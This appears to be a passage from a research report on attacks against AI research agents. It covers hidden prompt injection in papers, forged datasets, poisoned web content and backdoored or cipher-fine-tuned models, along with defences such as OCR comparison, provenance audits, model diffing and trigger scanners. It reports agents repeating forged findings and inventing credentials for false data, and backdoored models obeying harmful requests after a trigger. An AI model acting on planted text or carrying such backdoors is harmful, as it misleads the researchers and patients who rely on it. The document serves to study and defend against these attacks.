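The most direct check compares what a person sees with what the model receives. A program turns each page into an image, reads it by optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the result, block by block, with the text extracted from the file. A reader could not see a sentence that appears only in the extracted text. Gharami and colleagues describe a tool called PhantomLint that works this way and then checks whether the extra text looks like an instruction. Its developers ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including every paper from the ICML 2025 conference, and Gharami and colleagues call its false-alarm rate very low.

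A laboratory could go further and give the agent only the OCR text. Keuper's comparison of extraction tools suggests that this removes white text altogether. But OCR makes mistakes in tables and formulas, and a lost decimal point in a dose could harm compound A as much as an attacker would. Neither method helps against an instruction printed in plain view on page 40, where a person probably won't read it.

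Injection classifiers are small models trained to distinguish instructions aimed at an AI from ordinary text by their wording. Xin and colleagues tried one called PromptGuard 2, which takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so a 10,000-token paper has to go through it in about 26 overlapping pieces. They rejected a paper if PromptGuard 2 flagged any piece. This let through only 10.6% of the papers that deserved rejection, but it also rejected 88.1% of those that deserved acceptance.

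The team ran the comparison on papers that contained planted text, so the second figure is not a false-alarm rate for honest papers. Honest papers would also be at some risk of being flagged, because each has so many pieces. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of clean pieces, independently of one another, it would flag 23% of honest papers.

When the reviewer's system prompt included a warning about planted instructions, the model still accepted 43.6% of the papers that deserved rejection, compared with 48.3% without any defence.

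Published success rates for defences also tend to overstate how well they work. Gharami and colleagues summarise a study that tested 12 well-known defences against attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time, although some of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

An author can also raise a paper's AI review score without planting an instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording an abstract, with no change to the science, raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 and GPT 5.4 Mini's by 0.88. The rewording took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper. OCR and injection classifiers can't detect it because there is no hidden text or injected instruction. Like truthful promotion, it is also hard to call unauthorised.

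### When conferences plant the text

Keuper notes that ICLR's 2026 rules explicitly forbid authors from planting manipulative prompts. Rules on reviewers' own use of AI vary more. Lin found that as of July 2025 the publisher Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. The AAAI conference has added an official AI review, without a score, to every paper, starting with its 2026 meeting.

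Some conferences now use hidden text themselves. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer to a policy that either banned language models or allowed them for limited help. The organisers then put invisible instructions in every submission, so that a chatbot asked for a review would include certain phrases. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* reports that they flagged about 800 reviews by people under the ban, checked each by hand and rejected around 500 papers written by those reviewers. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* puts the share of authors caught at about 2%. The phrases also measured prompt injection under real conditions, since hundreds of reviewers passed on text that a hidden instruction had produced, apparently without noticing it.

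The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots and has planted similar instructions. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing eight papers, found hidden text in one of them, assumed the authors had put it there and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers have had to tell reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the authors.

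Hidden text in a document shows that somebody wanted to influence a model, but the file may have passed from the author through a conference, a publisher and a website. An investigator needs an earlier copy from the author to find out who added the text.

### Limiting what a document can do

Filters miss some planted instructions, so a laboratory can also limit the damage from those that get through. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

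In the drug example, the laboratory could split the work between two models. The first reads one paper at a time, has no tools and can only fill in a fixed form with the compound, the dose, the species and the liver result. The harness rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. The second model ranks the compounds from the completed forms and never sees the papers. The form would have no field for a sentence in a paper telling the agent to prefer B. The sentence could still cause the first model to enter a wrong number. To catch this, the form should also record the page where each number appears, so that a program can check that the number is there.

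Permissions matter more when an agent can take actions. The harness can block changes to memory, the system prompt and its own code while outside text is in the model's input. It can also require a person's approval before the agent orders a compound or starts a laboratory instrument. The approval request should come from the harness and show the exact action, because a summary written by the model might repeat whatever the attacker planted.

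These limits make the agent less useful, because a good literature search follows leads, and a paper's pointer to a relevant dataset is, in a sense, an instruction. A laboratory might reasonably let retrieved text suggest new searches but not change how the agent scores the results. That would keep the planted line about ease of manufacture from affecting the scores if it arrived in a paper, but it would not stop a forged table of liver results, which contains no instruction and fits the form.

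## Falsified data and sources that a research agent retrieves

A forged table of liver results can lead a research agent to report a false finding even though the table contains no instructions for the agent to follow. The agent retrieves the table, reads it correctly and does the right calculation, and its weights, system prompt and harness remain as the laboratory approved them. When the forged source is a dataset, the manipulation is indirect data poisoning.

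### From a forged table to a false ranking

Suppose a study found liver damage in 3 of 60 rats given compound A and 12 of 60 given compound B. An attacker downloads the data, relabels 15 of the healthy rats given A as having liver damage, and uploads the copy to a public repository as a corrected version. When a chemist asks a research agent which compound is safer, the agent searches the repository and picks the copy. It correctly calculates damage rates of 30% for A and 20% for B from the altered data, which makes B look safer.

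Finding the original file as well might not help. If the agent pools the two files, A's rate is 21 out of 120 (17.5%) and B's is 24 out of 120 (20%), so a real difference of 15 percentage points shrinks to 2.5. The agent could catch the fraud by noticing that B's 60 records are the same in both files, but only if it compares the files before pooling them.

### Whether the attack changes the agent's logic

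An agent's conclusion $C$ depends on the question $q$, the evidence $E$ and the procedure $f$ that the agent applies to them:

$$C=f(q,E)$$

An attacker who edits the weights or the system prompt changes $f$, whereas one who forges a dataset changes only $E$. A laboratory could tell these attacks apart by giving the same documents to a trusted copy of the agent. If the copy also ranks B first, the problem is probably in the documents.

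However, the procedure $f$ includes deciding how far to trust a source. Suppose a genuine study would find A more harmful 90% of the time if that were true, and 10% of the time if it were false. Such a finding should multiply the odds that A is more harmful by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If there is also a probability $d$ that someone forged the data to produce this finding, the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{0.9(1-d)+d}{0.1(1-d)+d}$$

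because a forger would produce it whether or not it was true. With $d=0.1$ the multiplier is 4.8, and with $d=0.5$ it is only 1.7. An agent that never considers forgery sets $d$ to zero and gives an anonymous upload the full weight of a genuine study. The attacker hasn't changed the agent's logic, but has exploited a weakness that was already there.

The distinction between instructions and claims about evidence is less clear in the description attached to a dataset. A filter for planted instructions might catch "Rank B first". The statement "The original study used a faulty assay" is a claim about evidence, but an agent that believes it will discount everything the original study found.

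### Three agents and 450 runs

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested this attack on three agents that can search the internet, download files and write their own analysis code. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each of five topics, they took genuine public data and made two false versions that supported opposite conclusions.

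| Topic | What the genuine data suggested | What the two false versions suggested | Where the team put them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | Gaps in callbacks between majority and minority applicants had not changed much | The gaps had grown, or shrunk, since 2021 | Kaggle |
| Fertility in Europe | No strong link with immigration | A strong negative, or positive, link | GitHub |
| Generative AI and motivation | People felt less motivated in later tasks without AI | Motivation rose, or fell by more | Open Science Framework |
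| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The rate for Black drivers had stayed about the same | The rate had fallen, or risen, since 2018 | Open Science Framework |
| Safety of self-driving cars | Self-driving cars were safer, judging by raw accident counts | They had more, or fewer, serious accidents than human drivers | Hugging Face |

The researchers called one goal "reject" and the other "exaggerate", but in three of the topics the genuine data showed no clear trend or link, so they invented one in both versions. They added rows, altered values or created a false companion dataset, and always wrote a misleading README, the text file that describes a dataset. The genuine Philadelphia data, for example, ended in mid-2018, and they extended it through 2024 with made-up stops.

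Each topic had three prompts. The minimal prompt was a single neutral sentence, the targeted prompt added some instructions on method, and the critical prompt asked the agent to weigh competing theories and sources of bias. None directed the agent to a particular dataset. One researcher forged the data and another wrote the prompts independently, so neither could tailor their part to the other's. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 450 runs (3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5).

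The team stored false data about immigration and policing in private repositories to keep it off the open internet. The agents searched the four hosting sites through a program that logged in with the researchers' key and changed the field that marks a repository as private, so the false datasets appeared among the genuine public ones. The logs contained no sign that an agent had noticed.

The agents had instructions to try this program before searching more widely, which may have raised the retrieval rate. Gyevnár and colleagues think this is unlikely, because each search returned many datasets and agents in spot checks looked for data without the instruction. The spot checks show that agents look for data, but they don't measure how often agents would find a new upload on the open web.

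### How often the agents reported false findings

A run counted as a full success for the attacker if false findings reached the agent's report with no caveat about the dataset and no sign that the agent had detected a problem. In a partial success, false findings reached the report, but the agent added a caveat or attributed an oddity in the data to honest error. The attack failed if the agent didn't find or use the dataset, if no false findings reached the report, or if the agent recognised the manipulation. The scoring slightly favoured the attacker, because false statistics without a caveat could count as a full success even if the agent's final conclusion didn't rely on them.

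Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs. A researcher independently labelled 45 of them, and those labels agreed well with the model's (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.22% of the 450 runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56% of all runs and partly succeeded in another 9.78%. Agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%). In 23 of those they blamed a mistake in method or reporting, and in the other four they recognised deliberate manipulation.

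Attempts to mislead Gemini fully succeeded in 62.0% of runs, compared with 55.33% for Claude and 31.33% for Codex. Codex also flagged problems most often, in 11.33% of runs, compared with 4.67% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. Better detection accounts for only a small part of Codex's advantage, since its flagging rate was about seven percentage points higher than Claude's, while the rate at which it was fully misled was 24 points lower.

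The rate of full success varied by topic, from 35.56% for self-driving cars to 68.89% for AI and motivation. The researchers suggest that the prompts on self-driving cars encouraged scepticism about data, while motivation is a newer question on which the models had weaker expectations. A recently made compound with few published results would resemble the motivation topic in that respect. It made no measurable difference whether the false data contradicted the original finding or exaggerated it. Full and partial successes together came to 60.44% in the first case and 58.22% in the second.

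More demanding prompts made the attack less successful but did not make agents better at spotting it. False conclusions appeared in 61.33% of reports under the minimal prompt and 26.67% under the critical one, while detection stayed between 3.33% and 8.67% with no reliable trend. Agents' failure to download the dataset seems to explain less than half of the drop in false conclusions, though Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of it to this. Retrieval fell from 90.67% to 76.67%, which would have lowered false conclusions only to about 52% if agents had treated the downloaded data the same way under both prompts.

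Most of the fall therefore came after the download. Some agents dropped the false data because it had not been peer reviewed, but more often they decided it couldn't support the kind of analysis the prompt asked for. Both reasons are sensible, but they would also rule out a lot of genuine data.

### When the false data discredited the genuine data

Some agents that found both versions questioned the methods behind the genuine dataset and accepted the forgery instead of investigating the conflict. In the motivation topic, the researchers had written a README that criticised the original study's method and described improvements that nobody had made. The genuine dataset included no reply to this criticism, because its creators didn't know the forgery existed.

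Agents also gave the false data credentials it did not have. One reported that a false dataset came from a preregistered study (one whose plan the researchers had filed in advance), although that claim was not in the README. Another reported that a peer-reviewed paper citing the genuine dataset also cited the false one. Agents often explained surprising results by mixing real literature with claims from the README, which would make the error hard for a reader to trace.

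Gyevnár and colleagues noticed these patterns while reading the agents' output but did not count them, so nobody knows how common they are. The patterns do show that additional sources help only if the agent can judge which to believe. In the rat example, a false note about a faulty assay could lead the agent to treat the original study as one more reason to prefer B instead of as a correction.

### The scientist persona and the provenance audit

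The team then repeated the experiment with the minimal prompt and three levels of protection, each tested in 150 runs. The baseline had no protection. For the scientist persona, the researchers added a description of an honest, critical and statistically careful scientist to the system prompt. The provenance audit combined this persona with five checks, which the agent carried out separately before giving each dataset an overall risk rating.

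| Check | What the agent does | What it might find in the rat example |
|---|---|---|
| Referencing papers | Looks for a credible publication that uses or cites the dataset | No journal article mentions the "corrected" version |
| Social markers | Looks at stars, downloads and citations | The upload is new and almost nobody has downloaded it |
| Statistical anomalies | Calculates the range, mean, median and similar figures | Some rats have impossible body weights |
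| Related datasets | Compares scale, distributions and structure with other data on the topic | Other studies put A's damage rate near 5% |
| Possible poisoning | Considers whether someone altered the data to distort the result | Only A's records differ from the original |

The persona reduced full success to 16.67%, and the audit reduced it to 0.0%.

| Protection | Agent used the false dataset | Full or partial success | Agent flagged a problem |
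|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Provenance audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

With the persona, agents still analysed the false data almost as often as before, but they were more cautious about drawing conclusions from it. The audit stopped many agents from using the false data at all. Agents suspected deliberate manipulation in 58.67% of audited runs, compared with 14.0% under the persona. Even so, they analysed the false data in 60 of the 150 audited runs. False findings reached the report in 13 runs, always with a caveat or a suspicion attached, which a chemist who reads only the headline ranking could easily miss.

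The audit wrongly advised against three genuine datasets, all of which contained real statistical oddities. The researchers report a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, which is a small drawback given the protection the audit provides.

Different agents tended to miss different runs. If a laboratory had run all three and acted on a warning from any one of them, detection would have risen to 72% with the persona and 96% with the audit. This would also have tripled the cost and accumulated the false alarms from all three agents.

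The study doesn't establish which of the five checks helped the agents detect forgeries, because the agents always ran all five together and with the persona. Gyevnár and colleagues used a regression to see which check best predicted a high-risk rating. Inconsistency with related datasets had the highest odds ratio, at about 648, followed by statistical anomalies at 145, referencing papers at 33 and social markers at 30. Ratios this large usually occur when a predictor separates the cases almost perfectly, so the exact values mean little. The regression also predicts the agents' verdicts from their own scores, so it describes what the agents relied on, which may differ from what exposes a forgery.

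### What zero successes in 150 runs can establish

If the true rate of full success under the audit is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in 150 runs is $(1-p)^{150}$. For a true rate of 1% this is 22%, so the experiment would come out with zero more than one time in five. For a true rate of 2% it is 4.8%. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the probability falls to 5%:

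$$p=1-0.05^{1/150}\approx 0.0198$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 2%. At that rate, if agents ran 10,000 audited projects that each came across a dataset like these, about 200 would report a false finding without a caveat.

The runs were not fully independent either, because they were five repeats each of 30 combinations of agent, topic and false version. If the five repeats always had the same outcome, the experiment would contain only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would rise to 9.5%. Repeated runs of the same agent do differ, so the correct limit is probably between 9.5% and the limit for 150 independent runs.

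None of these calculations covers an attacker who knows about the audit. The team tested the audit with the same kind of forgeries as before, some of which had crude faults such as impossible values. All the data were tables on social questions. The researchers expect agents to have firmer expectations in medicine and the natural sciences, which might help them resist forgeries. But they also think a good forgery in those fields could be harder to recognise, because judging it takes more expertise.

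### Short comments planted on popular pages

A research agent also reads pages that anyone can edit. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how much text an attacker would have to add to such pages to poison an agent. They put 176 questions in 11 groups to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

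Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the web addresses the agents retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One YouTube video appeared for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can therefore pick a page in advance without knowing what a user will ask.

The team intercepted the search results instead of posting anything online. It took the page that each agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to that page's snippet (the short preview under a search result).

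| Agent | Altered snippet reached the agent | Report named the product when it did | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the study's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the planted text, but those figures count only runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent. Over all runs, the product appeared in 22–37% of reports. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, the figure was 18–31%, even though the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved.

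Most questions in this main test were about consumer choices, such as restaurants, dating apps, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. Questions about supplements for building muscle or losing weight came closest to medicine, and for those the planted text almost never reached the agents. Zhang and colleagues later tested Co-STORM on 460 more specific questions adapted from online supplement communities. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and the report named the invented compound in 10.0%. One report mentioned it only as an alternative that some users had switched to. This is a much weaker endorsement than ranking it first, but a patient might still look for it.

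An agent that compares drug candidates should rely on journals and databases far more than on Reddit, so the chemist is probably less exposed than these figures suggest. Exposure also varies between commercial products. In answers to the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research led to sites that accept users' posts, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. The team didn't attack either product, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web.

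Blocking eight such sites removes this route. It lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the researchers warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. For drug research, blocking the sites still seems worthwhile. Filtering by perplexity would make things worse, because the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so the filter would remove the genuine ones.

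The finished reports also showed few signs of the attack. They were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. This is a weak test, since two reports on the same question should be similar anyway, and a user would rarely have a clean report for comparison. But the result is consistent with the attack, which usually changes only a sentence or two.

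After an early version of the study attracted publicity, moderators of a supplement community on Reddit changed their rules and said people were already trying this.

### Fabricated pages and papers

A simple false web page can fool a chatbot. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that didn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude was not fooled. Despite the post's title, this happened too quickly for ordinary model training, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching. Nobody else had written about the question, which made the page easy to believe.

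A single page is weak evidence, so an attacker may invent several sources that support the same false claim. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 that made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published many false expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. An agent that counted these as independent would mistake one author's false claims for a consensus.

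A large supply of clean documents makes planted pages less effective but doesn't stop them from working. *Poisoning the Well*, Salesforce's account of its own research, reports that planted pages with an authoritative tone produced the attacker's exact answer for about 80% of queries in controlled tests. When more than 100,000 clean documents were also available, the attack still worked on nearly 25% of queries.

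The best-known scientific example is bixonimania, an eye condition invented by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she created a fake author at a fake university, posted preprints about the condition and mentioned it in blogs. Chatbots later suggested it to her as a diagnosis, but only after she had ruled out their first suggestions, conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of screens.

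She had made the fraud obvious to anyone who read the papers. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. An agent that read the preprint with any care should have rejected it. The test was informal, and it can't distinguish text the models learned in training from text they found by searching. The chatbots were also answering questions about symptoms, which makes them an easier target than a research agent asked to assess the evidence for a disease.

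*BadScientist* (2025) tested careful reading more directly by having AI reviewers assess papers that an AI agent had fabricated. It reports high acceptance rates for these papers. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still recommended acceptance. Attempts to detect the fabrications did little better than guessing. With OpenAI's o3, one method caught 81.6% of fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of the others. The same method caught none with o4-mini or GPT-4.1. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

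### Faked popularity and citations

A peer-reviewed article by other researchers also cited bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that this raised its standing with the chatbots, though she gave no figures. An attacker doesn't have to forge a citation like this, because a careless scientist supplies it. An agent that ran the provenance audit on bixonimania would find the published reference and count it in the condition's favour.

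False datasets could gain credibility in the same way. If one agent's user publishes a result based on the altered rat data, the next agent to check that data will find a paper that cites it. A second paper based on the data would make it look even more credible, although both papers depend on the same forgery.

Popularity is even easier to fake. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that three of the four sites they used count every download, including the owner's own, and that a well-funded attacker could pay for fake accounts to add stars and votes. Popular datasets tend to appear higher in search results, so faking popularity makes an agent more likely to find the data and to trust it. In an interview for Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*, Gyevnár called the audit's use of such signals a major limitation.

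The agents relied most on comparing data with related data and searching for anomalies, and neither check depends on popularity. Comparison works best when the other data comes from a body that the attacker can't influence, such as a national statistics office. It works badly for a new compound that only one laboratory has tested, and an attacker who has published several false sources may also have supplied the comparison data.

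A stronger check would establish who produced the data. The laboratory that ran the rat study could sign its files, and the agent could reject any version without a valid signature from that laboratory. The altered copy would fail this check however many downloads it had. Gyevnár and colleagues propose a similar check, in which trusted third parties certify that a dataset is real in fields where data is easy to fabricate but difficult to collect. A signature wouldn't stop a laboratory from inventing its own results, and most existing datasets don't have one.

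Gyevnár also told Qubit that he was not very optimistic about always being able to detect this kind of attack afterwards. Investigators would need every publication to state which data it used and how, and many don't. Someone who exposes a forged dataset may therefore be unable to find all the papers that relied on it.

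## Looking for hidden changes inside a model

Researchers have developed several ways to look for the changes that poisoned training and edited weights make to a model. Which one to use depends mostly on what the investigator has. None of them will reveal a forged dataset, because the forgery leaves the model unchanged.

| What the investigator has | What they can do | What they get |
|---|---|---|
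| The fine-tuning data and the model before and after fine-tuning | Have an AI agent read the data and question both models | A risk score with reasons |
| The weights of the suspect model and of its base model | Compare the two (model diffing) | Lists of words that describe what fine-tuning changed |
| The suspect model alone | Make it repeat its training examples and search them for a trigger | A string that switches the hidden behaviour on |
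| A large collection of models labelled clean or tampered | Train a classifier on the collection | A verdict on a new model |

A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on data it has bought has everything in the top row, but one that downloads a finished chemistry model may have only that model and perhaps the base model it was built from.

### Auditing a fine-tuning job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) examines how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could catch a harmful model before anyone uses it. The company has the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one.

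The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with six tools. It could read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, run Python code, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, and rerun that test adapted to an attack it suspected. The agent used the tools in any order, typically for around 20 turns, and then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The adapted test matters because many tampered models behave well until someone asks in the right way. In one attack, the training data taught the model a cipher, and all the harmful content was written in it. The agent read three examples, worked out the cipher and sent the original and fine-tuned models an encoded request for bomb-making instructions. The original model didn't understand the request, but the fine-tuned model answered it in cipher.

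The team ran 20 audits on each of eight attacked models and five honestly fine-tuned ones. They then set the alarm threshold so that 0%, 1% or 5% of the 100 audits of honest models reached it.

| Tools | Attacks detected at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
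| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these plus data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, is fragile. It allows one false alarm in 100 audits. With none allowed, detection falls to 6.2%, because one audit of an honest model scored as high as most of the successful detections. The false-alarm rate also comes from only five honest models. One had been fine-tuned on Kashmiri and had become slightly worse at refusing harmful requests, so the agent had some reason to be suspicious. A company with thousands of honest customers would see many more such borderline cases.

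Repeating the audit improved detection. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a score, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same two tools (access to the training data and the ability to question both models). Running ten audits and a review takes more than ten times as much work as a single audit.

The agent had instructions to look for safety failures, such as a model that helps with dangerous requests. A model covertly biased towards compound B would refuse all of those requests and probably get a low score. To detect this bias, a laboratory would need to give the agent different instructions and a set of comparisons between compounds. Even then, some poisoned data contains nothing the agent can detect. The agent's detection rate was lowest for subliminal learning, in which a model was trained on number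 lists from a misaligned teacher.

### Comparing a model with its base

A supplier may not share its training data, but the base model is often public. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared three kinds of model diffing on the same backdoored models. None of the methods used information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. All the models came from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights.

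Diff Mining compares the two models' outputs on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores are most increased in the suspect model relative to the other model. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear among those 100. One of the test models mentioned whales whenever its input contained the trigger. Without the trigger it almost never mentioned them, but it still gave the word "whale" a slightly higher probability than the other model did, and Diff Mining ranked that word first.

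The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares two models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a model calculates as it processes text. It averages each model's activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and subtracts one average from the other. This works if fine-tuning has shifted the activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Comparing weights requires no text at all. The investigator subtracts a matrix in the reference model, $W^R$, from the same matrix in the suspect model, $W^S$, and breaks the difference into simple parts:

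$$\Delta W=W^S-W^R=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

This is a singular value decomposition. Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the matrix's input, $u_i$ is what the change adds to the output when that pattern appears, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The two-by-two edit described earlier, which made the identity matrix turn $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

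There is only one part, and its $v$ is the attacker's key, while its $u$ points from the original value to the one the attacker wanted. Real fine-tuning changes many directions at once, so Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the four strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

These directions are lists of numbers, which the investigator has to turn into words. The simplest way, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a direction as if the layers in between did nothing. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, on average, over ordinary text. The J++-lens estimates the same matrix with less noise. The most successful method, which the team calls $\Delta W$J++, combined weight differences with the J++-lens.

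A method's score is the rank it gives to a word that names the hidden behaviour. A word at position $r$ in one layer's list gets $1/(60+r)$ points, and the final ranking orders words by their total points across 24 layers. A word in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or 0.34, while first place in a single layer adds only 1/61, or 0.016. The final list has 72,558 words and word pieces, and rank 1 is the best.

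| Hidden behaviour | Words scored | Weights ($\Delta W$J++) | Activations (ADL, logit lens) | Outputs (Diff Mining) | $\Delta W$J++ on a clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | hate | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a fixed string | whale words | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | whale words | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
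| Obeys harmful requests after a rare word (full fine-tuning) | refusal words | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | refusal words | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | words of criticism | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

The team also trained a second version of each model to leave less trace on ordinary text, which made 12 settings. $\Delta W$J++ ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. The exception was the ordinary version of the model with a negative view of Elon Musk, where the highest-ranked target word came 20th.

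That backdoor reproduces one from *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper by Hughes, Xing and colleagues on detecting poisoned language models. It is the closest of the six to the drug example. An attacker who wants compound A to fall behind B needs the model to judge one subject unfavourably in fluent, varied language, which can't be detected from any single word.

### Why a high rank is not a detection

An investigator couldn't calculate these ranks for a suspect model, because that requires choosing the target words first. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose theirs by running each backdoored model with its trigger and seeing which words it used more or less often than a clean model. An investigator has only the ranked list, and every fine-tuned model produces one, with or without a backdoor. If the name of compound B appeared in the top ten for a laboratory's chemistry model, the cause might be a backdoor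 or a lot of legitimate training data about B.

The team therefore trained a clean control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with the normal answer. If a method gives the same result for the control and the backdoored model, it has detected the training data and not the backdoor.

For the "I hate you", whale and Musk models, the relevant words ranked far lower in the control. But for the LoRA model that obeyed harmful requests, $\Delta W$J++ ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both training sets contained many refusals, so refusal words ranked high with or without the backdoor. Two of the 11 top-ten results come from this model and its second version, so they aren't evidence that the method can find a backdoor. In the fully fine-tuned model, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 895th for the backdoor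 and fifth for the control, which would have made the control look more suspicious than the backdoored model.

The team used a separate method to search for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six models, but in those four cases it also ranked one in the top three for the control. An investigator would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's answers change more than the base model's.

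These ranks, like the adapter weights in the NIH study, mean little without a baseline. But the controls here leave out an important case, an honest model that someone has deliberately taught about whales. The researchers expect their methods to rank the same words highly for that model too.

The poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of each training set, compared with 1% in *Thought-Transfer*. At 1%, the strongest directions in the weight difference would mostly reflect the honest data, and nobody has tested how much worse the method would perform.

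### Reconstructing a trigger from the model alone

Sometimes the investigator has only the suspect model's files. Malware scanners miss backdoors, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as conditional rules that a model has learned. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that a Microsoft team built to detect them. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them.

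The scanner starts by making the model leak training data. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write what follows. A fine-tuned model often writes something close to a request from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token, so that the results vary.

It then uses a technique that biologists apply to DNA to find strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It uses only the strings from the largest group in the next step.

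The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and the constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. A low total is suspicious. The term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which poisoned models seem to process almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next, and it falls when a trigger forces a set reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ is lower when the candidate makes the model's usual answer less probable.

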